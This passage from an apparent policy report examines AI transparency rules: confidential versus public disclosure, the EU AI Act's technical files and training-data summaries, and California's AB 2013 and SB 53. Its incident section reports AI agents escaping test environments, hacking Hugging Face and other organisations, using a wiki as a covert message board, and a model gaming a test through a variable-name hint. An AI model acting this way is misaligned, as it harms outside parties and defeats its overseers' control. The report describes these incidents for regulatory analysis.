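Keeping test questions secret also makes a test harder to repeat. Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and the prompts, and only AI21 Labs and IBM did so for tests of ability. But a later model might memorise the published prompts. A tester can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by publishing the scoring code, a few sample questions and questions no longer in use. A regulator with its own well-written secret questions would have an advantage over the scientific community here.

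### Loss of candour

People may report mistakes more freely if the reports stay private. In aviation, the usual example, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and people who report get limited immunity from penalties. Bommasani and colleagues note that reporting can be poor even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and suggest legal protection and other incentives for those who report.

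AI companies have similar reasons to withhold information. In the Index, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' abilities, but only four published results from pre-release risk tests at the time of release. Wan and colleagues point out that ability results help a company sell its product, whereas someone suing the company may be able to use its risk results. The figures can't show how many of the other nine companies ran risk tests and withheld the results.

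The aviation system offers less support for regulator-only disclosure than it appears to. Its reports go to NASA, which is not the regulator. By contrast, a developer reporting an incident to an authority that can fine it may fear the authority more than the press, even if the report stays secret. NASA also removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database, so the public can still learn what went wrong.

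Aviation's confidential reporting system would be difficult to copy because there are few frontier developers. A pilot's report is one of thousands, but readers could often guess which company a report on a frontier model came from. Confidentiality might still help with near misses that outsiders would not otherwise hear about. It is less useful for events that users or researchers have already noticed. Some developers voluntarily publish unflattering incidents, as Anthropic did when Mythos 5.1 broke out of a test environment, but outsiders can't know which incidents they leave out.

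### How the California report weighs the costs

In the 2025 report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security, trade secrets and other interests. They argue that the AI industry does not yet have to choose between them, because its disclosure practices are so immature that companies could publish more with little or no harm to these interests.

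They argue that privacy is rarely an obstacle to reporting, because most of the information they want isn't personal. They also argue that reporting need not slow innovation much, since companies already produce much of the material for their own use. In the United States, a law that compels a company to speak may violate the First Amendment, but courts are more likely to uphold it if the required information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. They write that sensitive commercial information can go to government "at little risk" if the government has good information security.

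Even so, they conclude that policy should often give priority to public disclosure, because government has limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice when a technology is doing harm. They also worry about "transparency washing", in which companies hand over information and nothing changes. Public disclosure makes this less likely because more people can act on the information.

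The oil industry is one example of the harm secrecy can do. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. Sharing the research confidentially with officials might have helped them, but other scientists and voters would still have had only the public statements to go on.

Some commenters on a draft of the California report wanted more restricted disclosure, including redaction. SB 53 later allowed developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, warned in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information "behind closed doors". It argued that private disclosure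 alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. Its researchers had reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports by or about 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

### Whether confidential files stay confidential

The second part of the harm premise depends on the government keeping its files secure, which is the condition that the California report attaches to its "little risk". Regulators don't always manage this. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech disclosed that the attackers had accessed documents submitted in the application for their COVID-19 vaccine, which were stored on one of the agency's servers. BioNTech said that the attackers had not broken into its own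 systems or Pfizer's in this incident.

In January 2021 the agency reported that some of the documents had appeared online and that the attackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The forgery was harder to expose because readers had no official public copy of the emails to compare with the leaked versions.

The EU still authorised the vaccine later that December, and one breach is too little evidence to estimate how often regulators lose files. Companies also suffer breaches, but every additional copy adds to the risk. Suppose each organisation holding a file has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then 2% with one holder and almost 10% with five. A regulator is also an attractive target because it may hold files from several competing developers.

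The harm from a theft at a regulator depends on what is stolen. If someone stole a training compute figure, the developer would lose a modest commercial advantage. A stolen set of answers about biological weapons, or the stolen weights of a model without safeguards, could do irreversible harm. For such material, officials could run their tests on the developer's own secure systems and keep only their conclusions, so that a break-in at the agency would not expose the material itself.

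## What the EU AI Act gives to the AI Office

In the EU, the receipt premise depends mainly on the technical file that the AI Act requires most developers to keep on each general-purpose model. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

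The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Article 53, the main article on documentation, stayed the same. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and Article 53 has no such marks.

### The technical file

Annex XI lists what the file must contain under Article 53(1)(a). The list, which Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces, has two sections. Section 1 applies to every general-purpose model, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It requires the architecture, parameter count and training compute, all of which OpenAI stopped publishing with GPT-4. It also requires the developer's main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

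Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Article 53(1)(b) requires a separate, shorter document for businesses that build on the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of that document. The table compares the two documents on the seven items and adds the incident reports that Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk.

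| Item | For the AI Office | For businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Architecture, design specifications and reasons for the main choices; with systemic risk, also how the software components fit together | Architecture |
| Parameter count | Number of parameters | Number of parameters |
| Training compute | Computing resources (for example, number of operations), training time and energy consumption | Not listed |
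| Training data | Type, origin, number of data points, main characteristics, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and checks for bias | Type, origin and methods of curation |
| Evaluation results | Results; with systemic risk, also the criteria, metrics and methods | Enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Safeguards | Acceptable use policy; with systemic risk, also adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | Acceptable use policy |
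| Incidents | Not in the file; with systemic risk, separate reports under Article 55 | Not listed |

Surprisingly, businesses are supposed to receive the parameter count, which many developers treat as a trade secret. The number would not stay secret for long if thousands of customers knew it. However, Article 53 makes the duty to share it subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a developer could argue that it may withhold the number or give only a rough range.

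The annexes specify the subjects developers must cover more clearly than the precision required. Annex XI does not specify how far a developer may round its compute figure or whether the figure must include abandoned training runs. The Commission may adopt further rules on measuring compute and energy so that the figures are comparable and verifiable.

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either document if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for architecture and parameter count, which anyone can then look up, but less sense for training compute and training data. An exempt developer doesn't have to publish its training compute, and Article 53 doesn't require it to record the figure for the AI Office. On training data, the article requires it to disclose only the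 public summary of training content.

### The Model Documentation Form

To help developers comply, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Transparency Chapter*, from the Future of Life Institute, reproduces the first, which comes with a Model Documentation Form. The Form combines the requirements of the two annexes and shows which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for businesses building on the model.

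Developers that sign the Code must have all this information on record when they release a model. They must update the record when the model changes and keep old versions until ten years after release. But they don't send the record to the AI Office. At release, they only have to publish contact details that the Office and businesses can use to request information, so the Office can supervise a model for years without seeing its parameter count.

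The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it may ask only for entries that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the Office. These limits protect developers from officials who might collect secrets just in case, but they also make some useful research harder. To study whether safety testing was keeping pace with training compute across the industry, for example, the Office would have to send each developer a request and justify it.

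If businesses need more information to understand a model or to comply with the Act, a signatory must normally provide it within 14 days, whereas the AI Office sets a deadline in each request it makes.

The Code only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish some or all of the documentation, so a developer that considers this and publishes nothing has still kept its commitment.

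### Frameworks and Model Reports

Developers of models with systemic risk have to send the AI Office some documents without waiting for a request. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes a framework in which each signatory explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The signatory defines levels of risk, explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest level they have reached so far.

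Signatories must finalise the framework at least two weeks before they release the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it, so the Office should have it about a week before release. At least once a year after that, signatories assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it, and identify any instances in which they did not.

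The other document is the Model Report, which covers a single model. It describes the model and its behavior, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and presents the results of the risk assessment. Signatories give it to the AI Office by the time they release the model. Officials therefore have no guaranteed time to read the report before the public can use the model, and the developer doesn't need their approval to release it.

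Under Measure 10.2 of the chapter, signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. The developer first judges whether publication is necessary, and outsiders who disagree must do so without having read the full report.

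### What a checker could do with these documents

An official with all of these documents could critique a developer's methods well. For a model with systemic risk, the file must include the criteria and metrics of the evaluations. A complete file on GPT-6 Astra should therefore contain OpenAI's rule for counting refusals and its thresholds for the biology tests. OpenAI published both, but other developers might not publish theirs.

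The file does not contain enough information for an audit. Annex XI requires a compute figure but not the records of chip use behind it, so an official has nothing in the file to check the figure against.

The documents also give officials little data to re-analyse. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which can show an official what a test was like. But if a scoring error affected one answer in ten, five random samples would include none of the affected answers about 59% of the time. To find such an error reliably, the official would need most or all of the answers.

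Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include logs, transcripts or scoring code. It has a separate power to get access to the model, which it would need to repeat a test. The AI Office can therefore get what a checker needs, but mostly in two steps, first the required documentation and then the additional information, and the official has to know what additional information to ask for. In the protein test where OpenAI's models took a hint from a variable name, an official who saw only the final scores would have had little reason to ask for the transcripts.

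Developers also write these documents themselves. In an open letter in November 2026, the European organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

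The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat is weaker if the developer doesn't expect to be caught, but insiders make detection more likely. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for reports from businesses that build on models. An employee who knows that a compute figure leaves out half the training runs can therefore tell the Office, even if the Office hasn't asked about it.

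### Signatories and other developers

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's list doesn't include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

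The Act applies to these companies too. A developer that has not signed the Code must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright. Samwald and colleagues note that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The main difference for the AI Office is timing. Signatories of the Code have promised to provide an unredacted framework within five business days and a Model Report by release. A company that has not signed must still assess its risks and keep its technical file, but it has not accepted these deadlines, so the Office may have to formally request equivalent information from it.

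### Confidentiality and the right to EU documents

Article 78 of the Act restricts what officials may do with the information they receive. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 78*, the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code, and the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits. The Act makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing misconduct in the public interest.

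Officials must also keep the information secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the reason they obtained it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Deletion reduces the damage from a breach like the one at the European Medicines Agency. But it also means the regulator may not have the data when a new question comes up years later. The developer would then hold the only copy, and a signatory may discard its documentation ten years after release.

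The last paragraphs of Article 78 allow the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, and preserve the authorities' power to issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore discuss a developer's file with one of these regulators, even though a university scientist in Brussels could not read it.

That scientist does have a general right to EU documents. Regulation 1049/2001 allows any EU citizen or resident to request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

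The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest. In principle, someone could therefore ask for a Model Report without its trade secrets, or argue that the public interest in knowing about a dangerous capability outweighs the developer's commercial interest.

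Getting public access to documents the AI Office holds may be difficult in practice. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a case about access to a cartel file, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could presume that disclosure would harm commercial interests and investigations, without examining each document. An applicant can try to rebut the presumption, but has to do so without seeing the documents. The ruling concerned competition law and doesn't settle whether the same presumption covers documents under the AI Act.

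The right also covers only documents that an EU institution holds. If the AI Office never requests a technical file, it has no copy for the public to apply for, and if officials delete the file after using it, the right to that copy ends. The rule that developers send their files only on request therefore limits the public's access as well as the regulator's.

### The first requests for information

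*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler is a lawyer at Prighter, which represents AI developers in the EU. The document was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found it less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

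*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described two tracks, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* called the copyright requests an avalanche, which suggests they made up a large share of the total.

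In an October speech, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, named three topics on the safety track: security, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission did not name the companies at first. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) noted that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. In an October interview, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

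OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. This is some of the best available evidence on the receipt premise, because two companies that had signed the Code and were in regular contact with the regulator did not provide enough until it used its legal powers, and perhaps not even then. By late November, the Commission had asked both for more. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

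In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it was also preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests and the assessment. Any proceedings that could lead to fines will follow an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* that this regulation includes rules on access to the case file and on protecting confidential information.

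### Incident reports

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of the companies' control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

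Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code encourages candour by not treating such a report as an admission of wrongdoing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, as Euractiv reported, so the complaint is mainly about who heard first.

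Outsiders find it even harder to judge the timing of a later report. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks, but Regnier would not disclose when the report had arrived. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company met its legal duty.

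Less than a week later, researchers with no special access to OpenAI's files revealed that its agents had attacked RubyGems in May. RubyGems is a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Outsiders can often find such incidents because the victims have their own logs, whereas a mistake in a compute figure leaves no trace outside the company.

The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't cover some of these events. It exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, and the attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations in Anthropic's case happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Commission could act on them, but the people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code gives the Commission some support, since its signatories accept that they should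 assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is voluntary, and if the exemption covers tests before release, the AI Office may have to rely on what developers choose to tell it about them.

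## The EU's public summary of training content

The AI Act requires developers to publish one document about how they built a model, a summary of the content they used for training. Under Article 53(1)(d), the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. Developers of open-source models must publish one too.

According to Recital 107, part of the Act's introductory text, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights under EU law. To protect trade secrets, it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, a developer might name its main datasets and describe its other sources in a few sentences.

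The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. According to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should also help people exercise their data protection rights, help businesses judge how diverse the data is, and help academics examine a model's limitations and risks.

### The template

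The first section identifies the developer and the model, and covers the training data as a whole. The developer describes the languages in the data, gives the latest date of collection and picks one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 30 times as much. Maynard compared 11 entries and found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters in the top range.

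The second section deals with each source of data separately.

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
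| Scraped websites | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of content, and a list of the most relevant domain names |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; some information about any others |
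| Other sources, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used, so a summary never has to name more than 33 large datasets of each type. For scraped websites, the developer ranks domains by the amount of content it took from them and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

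In the last section, the developer explains how it respected website owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content.

The template protects trade secrets by requiring less detail about some sources than others. The European Commission reasons that rightsholders who license their work already know about the deal, so the public needs little detail about it. Naming a public dataset reveals less than naming a private one. The template requires the most information about scraping because owners of scraped websites usually have no contract with the developer and may not know that it used their content. It doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

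This reasoning works less well for private datasets from data brokers. An author whose articles are in such a dataset may have no contract with either the broker or the developer, but the summary only has to describe the dataset in general terms. A developer could therefore disclose less by buying a ready-made collection of web pages than by scraping the same pages itself.

Developers must publish the summary by the time they release the model. If they later train the model on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models released before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Developers may leave gaps in those summaries if finding the information would be impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must explain each gap. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the template correctly and can fine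 it if not, but it doesn't check whether the developer used a particular book or photograph.

### A worked example

Suppose that a large developer trained a model on 12 trillion tokens of text, including 5 trillion that its own crawler collected from 1 million domains. It might complete the scraping part of the template like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Crawler | ExampleBot |
| Purpose | Collecting web pages to train language models |
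| Behaviour | Obeys robots.txt, the file in which website owners tell crawlers what they may collect; does not bypass paywalls |
| Period | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Content | News, forums, reference works, government sites and computer code, mostly in English |
| Type of data | Text |
| Most relevant domains | A downloadable file of 100,000 names |

The summary would not include the 5 trillion figure, because the template requires only the overall range, "more than 10 trillion". If the listed domains supplied 4 trillion of those tokens, the other 900,000 domains supplied 1 trillion, an average of about 1.1 million each. A website could contribute as much text as several long novels without being on the list. A small firm that did the same crawl would list only 1,000 domains.

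A newspaper publisher could look up its domain in the file. If the domain is listed, the publisher knows that the developer trained on some of its content and which crawler to block in future, but not which articles the developer used. If it isn't listed, the developer may still have used the publisher's articles, since the site may be among the 900,000 or another site may have copied them. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary.

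The dates are the most useful entries for a researcher testing for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions in training. A test that first appeared in September 2026 can't have been in a crawl that ended in June 2026, and the latest collection date in the first section allows the same check for the developer's other sources. For an older test, the researcher could check whether the summary lists the site that hosts it. But if that site is a platform with millions of files, such as GitHub, the researcher can learn almost nothing from the listing about whether a particular file was collected. The template also has no field for how much the training data overlaps with tests.

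A researcher studying bias could sort the 100,000 domains by country or kind of website and find, for example, that very few are African. But the list doesn't have to include the amount of text from each site. If 10% of the domains are French, French sites might have supplied 2% of the text or 20%. The researcher also couldn't tell whether the developer repeated some sources during training to give them more influence.

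### What developers have published

For months, the largest developers published no summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a January 2026 search that found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

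The researchers graded these five documents on 242 points, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. Each point earned full, half or no credit, and more important points had more weight. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find and understand it. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

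Most large developers had published summaries by the time the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August. Two of the paper's three authors work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the grading. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that it had found 39 summaries by 7 August, including only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By early December the lab had found 80, including summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The table shows a selection of grades from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

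| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | C+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
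| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab also couldn't find summaries for 46 models that it thinks need one. They include four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had the highest score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist where it didn't look. It found OpenAI's summaries through a general help page and came across some others almost by accident.

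The grades measure how well a developer completed the template, which isn't quite the same as how much the public learns. Bria, an image-model developer, earned an A for usefulness partly because it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The researchers did not grade Apertus on the hardest part, the usefulness of its scraping section, because they considered it not applicable. A poor grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as mandatory.

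Still, the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic show why large developers got low grades. OpenAI's summary for Astra is seven pages long and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is eight, and much of each is wording from the template. Both name Common Crawl and no other public dataset, but they don't identify which of its periodic releases the developer used, so readers can't look up the web pages.

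Neither company listed the domains it had scraped. OpenAI described categories, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Anthropic also gave categories and said the sites included domains ending in .com, .org and .net, which is true of almost any large crawl. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. The template requires names and gives "example.com" as a model, although developers could argue that categories are enough because the Commission's notice calls for a list "in a summarised narrative form".

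Some answers do contain new information. Anthropic disclosed that some of its data came from physical texts it had acquired, and that it may train on its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data, whereas Anthropic gave only types of model. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained Astra on interactions with the model. That answer could easily mislead on its own, because OpenAI ticked "Yes" for interactions with its other products, which it said include ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

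The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 a score of 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness overall. For usefulness, the section on scraping scored only 24% and the section on public datasets 8%. These sections matter most to someone who wants to know whether a developer used a particular website.

### Objections from rightsholders and developers

Many rightsholders want to know whether a developer used their work, but even a perfect summary often wouldn't tell them. The Commission replies that the Act requires only a summary, not a list of individual works. That is a fair reading of the law, but it depends on rightsholders getting the list of domains. Without those domains, they may not know whom to ask or sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries that would help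 settle whether Anthropic had done so. Some developers, including Mistral, had also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

The extra time for older models has also drawn criticism. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to extend that time. Developers have mostly not done this. Anthropic published separate summaries for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and OpenAI stated that Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model. Coverage is still uneven. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI may not need a separate one if Sol is based on Luna.

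Developers complain more about listing domains, which could reveal how they choose their data, than about naming Common Crawl. The list includes only sites whose content the developer used, so a competitor could learn which sites passed its filters. Competitors would already expect the largest sites, but an unusual source of good data might be valuable to them. Google's concern about attackers who plant harmful pages also applies to the domain list.

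One compromise would be a search tool that lets anyone check whether a developer used a particular domain. Developers could then routinely answer rightsholders, as the Commission recommends, while competitors would have to guess domain names one at a time. Rightsholders would get most of what they need, but a researcher studying bias would still need the whole list.

Developers can also point out that the rule is unclear. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the "size of the content scraped" could mean file size, number of tokens or something else. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, adds that the top 10% could apply to each type of data or to all types together. Images and video take up much more space than text, so ranking by file size would put photo and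 video sites above newspapers. This ambiguity would explain lists that are hard to compare, but it doesn't justify publishing no list, since a developer could choose one method and explain it in the comments field.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's lawsuit

California also requires public documentation of training data, under a 2024 law, AB 2013, that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it and first used it. The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It has no exemption for small firms or open models, although it does exempt some security, aviation and defence systems, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal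 their training data?*

The EU's template is more specific than California's AB 2013, which doesn't require a list of domains or provide a standard form. AB 2013 also leaves penalties to other laws, probably the state's unfair competition law. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic broad, with little about specific datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues from the style of Anthropic's document that a chatbot wrote it, and that the company isn't taking the law seriously. The document's accuracy matters more than who wrote it, but readers have few ways to check whether it is accurate.

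Readers can at least compare OpenAI's California and EU disclosures. In the California disclosure, OpenAI said it began collecting data around 2018. In its EU summary for Astra, it said its web crawling ran from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, which starts before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as counting from the date of the oldest pages, but anyone who reads both documents can ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

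xAI sued California in December 2025, before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also argues that the law is too vague, takes its property without compensation and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

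On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than political speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

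xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which isn't enough to justify the law, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reported. California replied that the information helps customers choose between AI products, and that xAI hadn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that courts should be more lenient towards laws that require accurate information about products.

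xAI's trade-secret argument is strongest if the law requires details that would help a competitor. But xAI has published both a California disclosure and EU summaries without naming the websites it scraped. If California accepts such general descriptions, the law threatens few trade secrets but also tells the public little. If the state demands more, xAI has a better case. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

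The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. It will decide only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit. The lower court proceedings are on hold, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

The appeal could still affect other transparency laws. xAI wants the court to limit *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court doctrine that favours factual disclosure rules, to rules that prevent deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warns that this would call into question SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another frontier AI law.

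## What California's SB 53 publishes and what it keeps confidential

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish their general approach to catastrophic risk and a summary of the risks of each model they release. They must also send confidential reports on incidents and internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

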